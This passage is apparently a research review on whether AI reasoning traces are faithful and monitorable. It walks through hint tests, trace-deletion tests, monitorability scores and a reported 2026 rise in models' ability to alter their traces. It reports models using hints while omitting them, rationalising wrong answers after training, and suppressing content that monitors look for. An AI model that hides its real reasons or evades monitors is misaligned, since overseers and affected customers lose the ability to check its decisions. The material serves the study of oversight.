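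Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of the cautious explanations, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which readers already had the most difficulty spotting. Trust hardly changed with tone.

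Confident wording did affect trust in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The study's 68 participants asked an AI six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and decided whether to accept its answers. Each answer came with a sound or flawed rationale, which ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

Participants accepted 96 per cent of answers that followed a confident sentence, 84 per cent that followed a doubtful one and 91 per cent that followed neither. They accepted 94 per cent of answers with a sound rationale and 86 per cent with a flawed one. The confident sentence appeared equally often with sound and flawed rationales, so readers could not use it to judge quality, yet whether the sentence was confident or doubtful affected acceptance more than whether the reasoning was sound. Differences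 in study design may explain why only Sun and colleagues found an effect on trust. Their participants read explicit statements of confidence and could compare answers, while Park's participants each saw a single explanation with altered wording.

Accepting an answer with a flawed rationale is not always a mistake, though. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the correct answer that Miami is not on the West Coast comes with a rationale that places Miami in California. A reader who knows some geography should accept the answer but distrust the reasoning.

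### Layout and preference

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the reader pressed a button. They found no significant difference in trust or acceptance. With only 22 or 23 people per format, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and it had no group without access to a rationale. Still, the result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning.

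The structure of the text may matter more. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to assess GPT-5's work in six formats. These were:

- a direct answer;
- a plain series of steps;
- the most common result of several attempts, with a score for how often they agreed;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller problems;
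- a general template applied to the case.

The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic, and GPT-5 had answered all of them correctly in every format. The researchers then planted one error in some of the traces, so they knew where readers should find it.

Participants preferred reasoning shown as plans or as a series of smaller problems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the six formats for the factual questions.

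This result complicates an encouraging finding in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026). Schröppel's system divides a trace into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and partial result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and correct it if it is wrong. Participants rated this more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace. Staff may ignore a display they dislike, so these ratings matter, but they do not establish that people find more errors. Lim and colleagues give a reason to measure that separately. If the invented lender let its officers vote on a screen design, they might choose one that made them worse at finding errors.

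### Why readable reasoning can mislead

One possible explanation is that people mistake ease of reading, which psychologists call "processing fluency", for understanding. Fernandes and colleagues cite Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021), who found that fluent explanations make people feel they understand more even when their comprehension has not improved. They also cite Eiband and colleagues (2019), who found that explanations with no useful content can still affect trust in a system. An officer who follows every sentence about the 40 per cent limit may feel that he has assessed the application himself, when he has only read someone else's assessment.

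Fernandes and colleagues looked for signs of this in their own data. People who saw traces or summaries found the interaction more interesting and enjoyable than people who saw only answers, and those who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores by more. When the researchers controlled for enjoyment, trust no longer reliably predicted overestimation. This pattern is consistent with the fluency account, but it is indirect evidence. Enjoyment is not the same as fluency, and participants rated it after they had finished, so some may have enjoyed the task because they thought they had done well. Trust and enjoyment were also too closely correlated to separate their effects easily.

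Anchoring is another possible explanation. People who see a conclusion early tend to stay close to it, even when later evidence points elsewhere. An officer who reads "refuse" before he opens a file may look mainly for reasons to refuse. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude this by having every participant decide independently before seeing the AI's recommendation. The reasoning still increased agreement. Anchoring may add to the problem where staff see the recommendation first, but it cannot easily explain Chen's result.

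Checking also takes effort. Some full-trace readers in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues complained about length. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down". Yet the three groups rated their workload about the same, which may mean many people skipped the extra reading.

Researchers disagree about how the effort of checking an AI's reasoning affects reliance on its answers. Lim and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as showing that people verify an answer only when doing so is easy enough. Fernandes and colleagues take the same paper to predict that long, demanding explanations will reduce over-reliance, and say their own findings contradict that prediction. Lim and colleagues' interpretation fits the complaints better, since a busy reader who finds a trace tiring to check has little choice but to accept the answer or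 ignore the trace. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that brief reasoning increased agreement about as much as longer reasoning did. Shortening a trace may therefore save time without making readers more critical.

### When reasoning improves decisions

Showing reasoning can improve decisions if it stops people from wrongly overruling the model. In Chen's experiment, people with the same information as the AI made worse judgements than it did, so agreeing with it more often helped them slightly. When they also had the fit score, they made better judgements than the AI, so agreeing with it more often made their decisions worse.

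Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7 per cent of the time, and those who read the trace did so 58.9 per cent of the time. Among people who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was 80.0 per cent without an explanation and 63.6 per cent with a trace. These groups were small, and people classified themselves. But both experiments suggest that reasoning is most useful to readers who know less than the model and can worsen the judgement of those who know more. For example, a trace might help a new loan officer but lead an experienced colleague to make worse decisions.

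The task may also matter. Palod's participants judged a proposed answer to a technical problem, and a reader can check a line of arithmetic or algebra. The participants in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues chose the best of several verbal arguments, and a plausible paragraph gives a reader less to check. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024) for the broader point that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. The invented officer can check the 42 per cent against bank statements in a minute, but he has no similar way to check a claim that three addresses in two years make someone a poor risk.

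The best display can also depend on the AI's error rate. Fernandes and Palod both used answers that were wrong half the time, which gives wrongly accepted answers a lot of weight in the results. A lender would be unlikely to deploy such a model. Suppose instead that the invented model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that officers accept right and wrong recommendations at the rates Palod's participants did. They would judge about 59 recommendations correctly with no explanation, about 66 with arguments for and against, and about 72 with the full trace. The trace and the two-sided argument tied in the experiment, but the trace does better here because accepting right answers counts for more when most answers are right. An officer who accepted everything would judge 90 correctly. Real officers would probably accept more recommendations as they learnt that the model was reliable, so these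 figures are only illustrative.

### From online panels to trained staff

The researchers assigned people to displays at random, so their experiments can show that a display caused a difference in judgement. Researchers can also plant errors and count how many people find them, which is difficult with real cases whose correct outcome nobody knows. The findings are informative about ordinary readers using an unfamiliar system for the first time, particularly where the groups were large.

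These studies cannot show how trained staff would behave after months of use. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues spent about an hour or less on the task, and those in Chen's study received no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Over several hundred applications, an officer might learn that the model is weak on self-employed income and read the traces for those applications more closely. Or he might stop reading traces once most of them have proved unremarkable.

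Chen and colleagues suggest that experts may rely on AI less because they are confident in their own knowledge, or more if the reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field. Professional staff also have more at stake than a few cents per answer, since they may have to defend a decision to a manager or a customer. That could make them more careful, or it could make agreeing with the system seem safer.

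The field experiment at Tapestry suggests that staff may not err in the same direction as online participants. The company's allocators overruled the algorithm they could understand more often than the opaque one, while Chen's participants became more likely to agree with an AI once they saw its reasoning. The allocators knew their products and shops, and they were looking at a simple formula rather than persuasive prose. Neither experiment tested experienced staff reading persuasive prose, as loan officers would when reading a trace.

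## Testing whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

Researchers cannot tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it, so they run experiments. They change something in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, or they change the trace and check whether the answer changes. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can also compare the trace with what the model computed.

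### The hint test, worked through

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the hint test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to test questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

Later versions follow the same steps. The researchers run each question without a hint and record the answer. They run it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep only the cases where the model switched to that answer. They then count how many of the model's reasoning traces in those cases mention the hint as a reason.

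Suppose the invented lender runs 200 applications through its model twice, once as submitted and once with an added note saying that a manager expects approval. With the note, 60 recommendations switch from refusal to approval, and 21 of those 60 traces mention the note. The acknowledgement rate is

21 / 60 = 35%.

The other 140 applications do not count towards the acknowledgement rate, because the note made no visible difference to them. The lender therefore also needs to know the share of all recommendations that switched, which here is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. A model that followed the note in only five cases and never mentioned it would have an acknowledgement rate of zero, but would leave the lender with five unexplained approvals instead of 39. With a sample of only 60 cases, the true acknowledgement rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 24 and 48 per cent.

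Some of the 60 recommendations might have switched without the note. Two identical runs can end differently because the choice of each token is usually partly random, and a trace has no reason to mention a note that made no difference. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use a correction for this. They divide the raw rate by a factor α, between 0 and 1, that accounts for answers that flipped by chance, and cap the result at 100 per cent:

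corrected rate = min(raw rate / α, 1).

To estimate α, the lender could run the 200 applications again without the note. If six refusals turn into approvals, about six of the 60 switches were probably due to chance and the other 54 to the note. That makes α 54/60, or 0.9, and the corrected rate 0.35/0.9, or about 39 per cent. The correction is larger when a hint is weak. If half of the switches were due to chance, the corrected rate would be 70 per cent.

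Good design can make chance matches rarer. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, and only on questions that the model gets right without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. A lender's model can only approve or refuse, so the plain rerun is essential.

Researchers must also decide what counts as mentioning the hint. The manager's note might appear in a trace's list of the file's contents, for example, while the reasoning that follows relies on income alone. Most use another language model to judge this, and its instructions can change the result a great deal.

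### Changing the trace instead of the question

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and altered the reasoning. They used a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran four tests:

- **Truncation.** They cut the trace after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four did not change it.
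- **Added mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the trace.
- **Filler.** They replaced the whole trace with dots, to see whether the extra computing time improved the answers without any meaningful text.
- **Paraphrase.** They reworded the trace, to see whether the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

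The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra word problems, having the trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, and accuracy was 96 per cent with or without it. The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses its trace. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except algebra.

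Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing made little difference, so in this model the benefit seemed to come from the meaning of the text. The model is old, though, and its traces averaged four sentences, whereas a current reasoning model may write several pages.

An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret than one that changes. A model may notice an inserted mistake and correct it, which is a way of using the trace, but the test would count the model as ignoring the trace. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning written after the conclusion was settled can still be accurate, and that reasoning that affected the answer can still be unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a shortcut, in which information goes from the question to the answer without passing through the trace.

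Deletion tests are cheap enough for a deploying organisation to run. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models through their ordinary programming interfaces for one or two dollars per model per task. They removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed, then supplied each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to recover the answer. On 486 medical questions, removing any one sentence of Claude Opus's reasoning changed the answer less than 2 per cent of the time. On school mathematics, removing a sentence changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5 per cent of the time.

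Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter individually. Their results for Kimi-K2.5 show why both conditions are necessary. The model answered 2 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly without written steps and 96 per cent with them, yet removing any single step changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time. They conclude that the steps were interchangeable. Redundancy could also explain the result, because a later step often repeats a figure calculated in an earlier one.

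Some of the high scores are also puzzling. When Basu and Chakraborty gave o4-mini one sentence of its reasoning about whether a film review was positive or negative, it gave its original answer again only 1.6 per cent of the time, whereas a coin toss would match about half the time. The model may often have returned no usable answer to the altered prompt, which the test would wrongly count as sensitivity to the missing steps. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's raw reasoning trace, so the test can only have altered the reasoning that the model displayed.

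### Looking inside the model

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what happened inside Claude when it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. Claude wrote this explanation after answering, so the finding is evidence about rationales, not traces.

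*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that a leaning towards "yes" or "no" was partly present before the model had written any reasoning. The evidence came from probes, which are small programs that predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Like the addition study, this work requires direct access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service do not have.

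### What hint tests have found

In 2025, Anthropic tested how often two reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used to answer questions. On average across several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. When the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

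In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learnt to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of cases. They often wrote arguments for why the wrong answer was right. Such a trace could mislead an officer badly, because it would contain a full case for the recommendation but leave out what caused it.

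Anthropic advises caution about these figures because the hints were artificial, the questions were multiple-choice, and the tasks were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing. Harder tasks might produce more faithful traces, but the invented lender's affordability calculations are also easy.

Whether a trace mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned a strong harmful hint 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful hints less than 2 per cent. R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so these hints affected how it worked, and omitting them may not be harmless even where the model would have reached the same conclusion anyway. If the lender's model behaves similarly,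 its traces might mention the manager's note when it conflicts with the affordability figures and omit it when it supports them.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that, in over 9,000 test cases across 11 models, the models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but reported noticing them when asked directly. A model can notice a hint without acting on it, so an officer who asked the lender's model about the note would learn only that it had noticed the note. Requiring models to report hints led them to report some that did not exist and made their answers less accurate. Telling them they were being monitored did not help.

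Young's study is the broadest of these hint tests. He tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose trained parameters are published) on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

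The overall rate came from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Young also classified the same traces by searching for keywords such as "professor" and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. That method gave 82.6 per cent. For some kinds of hint the two methods disagreed much more:

| What the hint told the model | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
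|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The lender's note about a manager most resembles the expert's opinion, for which the rate was 54 or 97 per cent depending on who was counting. Many traces presumably mentioned the expert without presenting the opinion as a reason. The lender's own count of 21 out of 60 could change just as much with a different counter, so the lender would need a written rule for what to count and a second person to check a sample.

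Differences in method also make it risky to compare studies. Young's acknowledgement rate for R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's 39 per cent. He suggests that the gap may reflect his more explicit hints, his judge's acceptance of a broader range of acknowledgements, and the possibility that the hosted version of R1 may have changed.

### Ordinary questions and loan applications

Real users rarely plant hints, so some researchers look for the same problem in ordinary prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, with the second reversing the first. One pair asked whether a river is south of a particular salt flat and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. They asked each question ten times and flagged a pair only if the model was far less accurate on one version and its errors matched a general tendency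 to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type.

When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, and whether the salt flat was south of the river, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both. In one trace it compared the hemispheres, and in the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might pass on its own, and only by comparing them can a reader see that the model changed its standard of reasoning.

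Such pairs were uncommon. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with extended reasoning, was 0.04 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also mentioned hints only 25 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests, but the two figures have different denominators. Anthropic counted only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues counted every pair and used strict criteria. Hidden influences can therefore affect a model only rarely, even if it fails to mention most of those that do.

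Switched arguments do not prove a hidden leaning, because rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues acknowledge. But in about 18 per cent of the flagged pairs (the median across models), the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, so differences in recall cannot explain those cases.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and sets of job and university applications. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decision, then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers counted how often the tested model approved only the first version and how often it approved only the second. If the attribute makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The researchers flagged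 an attribute when the imbalance was too large to be chance and the model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions.

Religion was one of the flagged attributes. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where that sentence flipped the decision. In a sample pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. An officer who read only one of the traces would find a reasonable discussion of debt.

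The automatic editing sometimes produced unlikely applicants. A third of the effects found across all three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues also use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. A lender can still use the method, because it requires only applications and the model's responses.

### What traces mention and answers leave out

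Most of these studies examine traces, but customers usually see only the final answer. Young compared the two by searching each for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5 per cent of traces contained such words, against about 28.6 per cent of final answers. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
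| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Young concludes that models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress it in their answers. The keyword counts do not support so strong a conclusion. A trace that only restates the question will often contain the word "professor", and a long text has more chances to match than a short one. The prompts asked the models to select one of four options, so some final answers may have had little room for reasons of any kind. The 87.5 per cent figure probably overstates acknowledgement, since Claude judged the same experiment more strictly and found 69.7 per cent.

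The gap still matters to customers, whatever its cause. If the lender's model follows the manager's note but its letter to the applicant mentions only income and debts, she cannot learn about the note from the letter, though the lender might find it in the trace. Finding no improper reasons in a batch of customer letters therefore does not show that the model used none.

Reasoning summaries lie somewhere between the two, and there is little evidence about what they preserve. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that summaries are far shorter than the traces they summarise, and that one summary of a mathematics solution covered only the formatting of the answer. Neither finding shows how often summaries omit a hint that appears in the trace. A lender with an open-weight model could measure this by summarising the 21 traces that mention the manager's note and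 counting how many of the summaries also mention it. If 12 did, the acknowledgement rate would fall from 35 per cent in the traces to 20 per cent in the summaries.

### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. In an example they take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender, so they were incomplete. They were not necessarily unsound, because the skills they cited may also have influenced the choice.

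Hint tests detect only incompleteness, and researchers disagree about whether incompleteness is a form of unfaithfulness. Luo and colleagues treat it as one, but Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the two are distinct. Any written account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so they hold that a trace can accurately describe part of what produced the answer without mentioning the hint.

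They support this with tests on traces that a hint test had marked as unfaithful. Replacing such a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. In those cases the model had therefore been using the trace, although the trace did not mention the hint.

A second experiment separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. To measure the direct effect, Zaman and Srivastava added the hint to the question but supplied the trace the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but supplied the trace the model had written with it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, supplying the trace written with the hint also made the hinted answer more likely, even though that trace did not mention the professor. The hint had therefore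 influenced the answer by changing the reasoning.

Something similar could happen at the invented lender. The manager's note might lead the model to focus on the debt that ends in two months, and that argument might then produce a recommendation to approve. The trace would describe reasoning the model did use, but not why it gave that argument more weight than the 40 per cent limit.

Zaman and Srivastava also propose a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. They ran each question up to 128 times and kept the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If n runs switched and c of those mentioned the hint, the probability for that question is

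faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. They then average over questions. For one of the lender's applications, suppose ten runs switch to approval and three of those traces mention the manager's note. One randomly chosen trace has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. With three traces, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 35/120, or about 71 per cent.

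With the professor hint and 16 traces, the measure was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two in the main experiment. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as evidence that a single trace is often incomplete, and suggest that this is largely because of tight limits on length. But they gave the models more attempts without allowing longer traces, and Anthropic found that traces that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did.

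The measure will also rise with more traces if a model mentions the hint only occasionally. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 independent traces would contain at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the measure might just pick out lucky runs. They reply that luck should have raised it similarly for all three kinds of hint, but it hardly rose for hints in metadata and visual markers. However, it would also hardly rise if the model mentioned those hints very rarely. With a one in 1,000 chance per trace, 16 traces would contain a mention less than 2 per cent of the time.

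Their judging model is another weakness. It agreed with human annotators 80 per cent of the time, but a judge can reach high agreement easily when most traces contain no mention of the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test and another of their tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

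The objection is right that a trace can be useful even if it omits a hint, because an officer can still check the reasons it contains, some of which probably affected the recommendation. But for the 39 invented approvals whose traces omit the manager's note, he cannot tell that anything is missing, since he has only one trace per application. An investigator can run a suspicious application 20 times and read every trace, and faithful@k suggests that this may uncover influences that a single trace would not reveal.

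### What an organisation can test for itself

How much a lender can test depends on what its supplier lets it see and change:

| Test | What the lender needs | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Change one fact and rerun | Applications and recommendations | Whether that fact affects recommendations |
| Hint test on customer letters or summaries | The text that the system returns | Whether readers of that text would learn of the influence |
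| Hint test on traces | The raw trace | Whether the trace mentions the influence |
| Delete or corrupt steps | The raw trace, and a way to submit an edited one | Whether the answer depends on the written steps |
| Examine internal activity | The model's weights and specialist staff | Whether the stated method matches the computation |

Even without a trace, the lender can find out whether the manager's note, an applicant's religion or her address history changes recommendations. The smaller the effect, the more applications these tests need. In the invented example, 200 are plenty to detect a note that changes 60 recommendations. A difference of 3.7 percentage points would be only seven or eight applications in 200, which random variation could easily hide. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had 2,500 loan applications.

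A lender without the raw trace cannot tell whether its model left an influence out of the reasoning or the influence was lost in the summary. It also cannot run a proper deletion test, because removing a sentence from a summary does not remove the corresponding step from the trace. Testing an open-weight model instead would not establish how the lender's own model behaves, since even related models differ. In Young's study, the acknowledgement rate was 68.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 56.3 per cent for QwQ-32B, which is from the same family. For the same reason, the lender would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

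Another option is to change the recommendation to match the stated reasons. Luo and colleagues ran a case once, used a second model to find the facts that the first did not credit in its explanation, removed those facts from the input, and ran the case again. They compared how much each piece of information affected the answer with how often the model credited it. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised the correlation to only 0.48 and 0.57.

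This method requires no trace, so a lender could use it with a hosted model. If the first explanation cited only income and repayments, the second run would exclude the manager's note and the three addresses, so neither could affect the result. It would also exclude the debt that ends in two months if the first explanation did not mention it. The lender would therefore need a list of facts that must stay in every application, whether or not the model cites them.

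## Whether written reasoning stays informative as models improve

A trace that omits a hint may still contain much of the work behind an answer. The harder a task is for a model, the more of that work the model has to write out, and a task that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor. An organisation that finds traces useful now may therefore find them less useful after an upgrade.

### Hard tasks and written steps

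Korbak and colleagues argue for reading traces because a transformer uses written text as working memory. If a task is hard enough to need that memory, anyone who reads the trace can see part of the calculation. They apply the argument to severe harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack. To carry one out, a model would probably need elaborate planning, and it would have to write some of that planning down.

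The same argument applies to less dramatic work. Suppose a self-employed man sends the invented lender two years of statements from three bank accounts. To estimate his income, the model has to match transfers between the accounts to avoid counting them twice, allow for tax, and average very uneven months. If it cannot do all this internally, some of the subtotals have to appear in the trace, where the officer can check them. They might not appear for the earlier applicant, because the model may be able to do that simple sum internally.

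This difference helps explain why traces can do badly on hint tests and still be useful. Following a hint often requires no intermediate steps, as when a note that a manager expects approval sways a recommendation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that traces can still be highly informative, because a model that must work something out to use a hint tends to do so in writing.

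However, a model that must write out some of its reasoning can still leave out the rest. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states this objection in its title ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The invented model might need the trace to add up the self-employed man's income, yet decide without writing it down that a monthly payment from his sister is a loan and not a gift. The officer could check the arithmetic but would not see the judgement that mattered most. He might not understand the text either, since it only has to be usable by the model.

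### Measuring monitorability

An incomplete trace can be enough for monitoring if it contains what the observer is looking for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its trace that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves the intention out.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, proposes three kinds of test. In intervention tests, which resemble hint tests, researchers change the input and check whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests concern how the model reached its answer, and outcome-property tests concern a feature of the result, such as a hidden fault.

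Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released much of the test data and code, including code for a score called g-mean². This is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of sound cases that it leaves alone. Suppose a monitor reads the invented lender's traces and flags 80 of 100 recommendations that the manager's note affected, and correctly clears 90 of 100 that it did not affect. Its score is

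0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A monitor that flagged every recommendation would catch all the real problems but clear none of the sound cases, so it would score zero.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone. Exame (2026) describes studies in which the reasoning revealed problems that reviewers missed when they saw only the actions. It also reports one test in which an AI reviewer given the full reasoning missed more violations than one given only the actions.

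### Two proxies for monitorability

Researchers cannot easily measure how well a model could hide something, because it is difficult to get a model to try its hardest to hide it. They instead track two related abilities. Unwritten reasoning is how hard a task the model can do without writing any steps, and controllability is how far it can alter its trace when told to. A model that is good at unwritten reasoning may not need the trace, and a highly controllable model may be able to choose what goes into it.

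Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, using 43 sets of test tasks. It reported the results as a time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, the horizon was roughly three minutes of human work. The horizon for frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019.

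The main early evidence on controllability came in March 2026 from researchers at OpenAI and several universities. According to Business Standard, they tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the trace, such as avoiding a keyword, changing the style or inserting a phrase. The controllability score is the share of traces that followed the instructions, and it ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 15.4 per cent. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also reports low scores for most models, below 10 per cent.

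Misunderstanding alone does not explain why the models broke the instructions in their reasoning, since The Decoder reports that they followed such instructions in their final answers between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time. In one case, researchers told GPT-5.2 not to write "XOR", a term from logic, in its reasoning. It used the term, remarked on the mistake, and then used the term four more times.

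OpenAI called the low scores good news for monitoring. A model that cannot keep a single word out of its trace when asked would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by no more than four percentage points.

This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but it does not rule out ordinary omissions. In Anthropic's hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out most of the hints it had used, even though researchers had not told it to hide them. A model doesn't need special control over its trace to omit something it never had to write down. The invented lender's model could therefore have a controllability score near zero and still fail to mention the manager's note.

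A single score can also combine abilities that have different implications for monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) separated adding text to a trace, changing its style and suppressing content. Models that were good at adding text tended to be good at changing style too, but not at suppressing content. In a comparison of 12 models, those that were better at adding text or changing style were mostly easier to monitor, while those that were better at suppressing content were sometimes harder to monitor. A lender has more reason to worry about a model that can keep its reliance on address history out of the trace than about one that can add a heading on request.

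### The decline in 2026

The reassuring scores of March 2026 did not last. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and The Stack quotes its own documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the controllability scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces altered as instructed |
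|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

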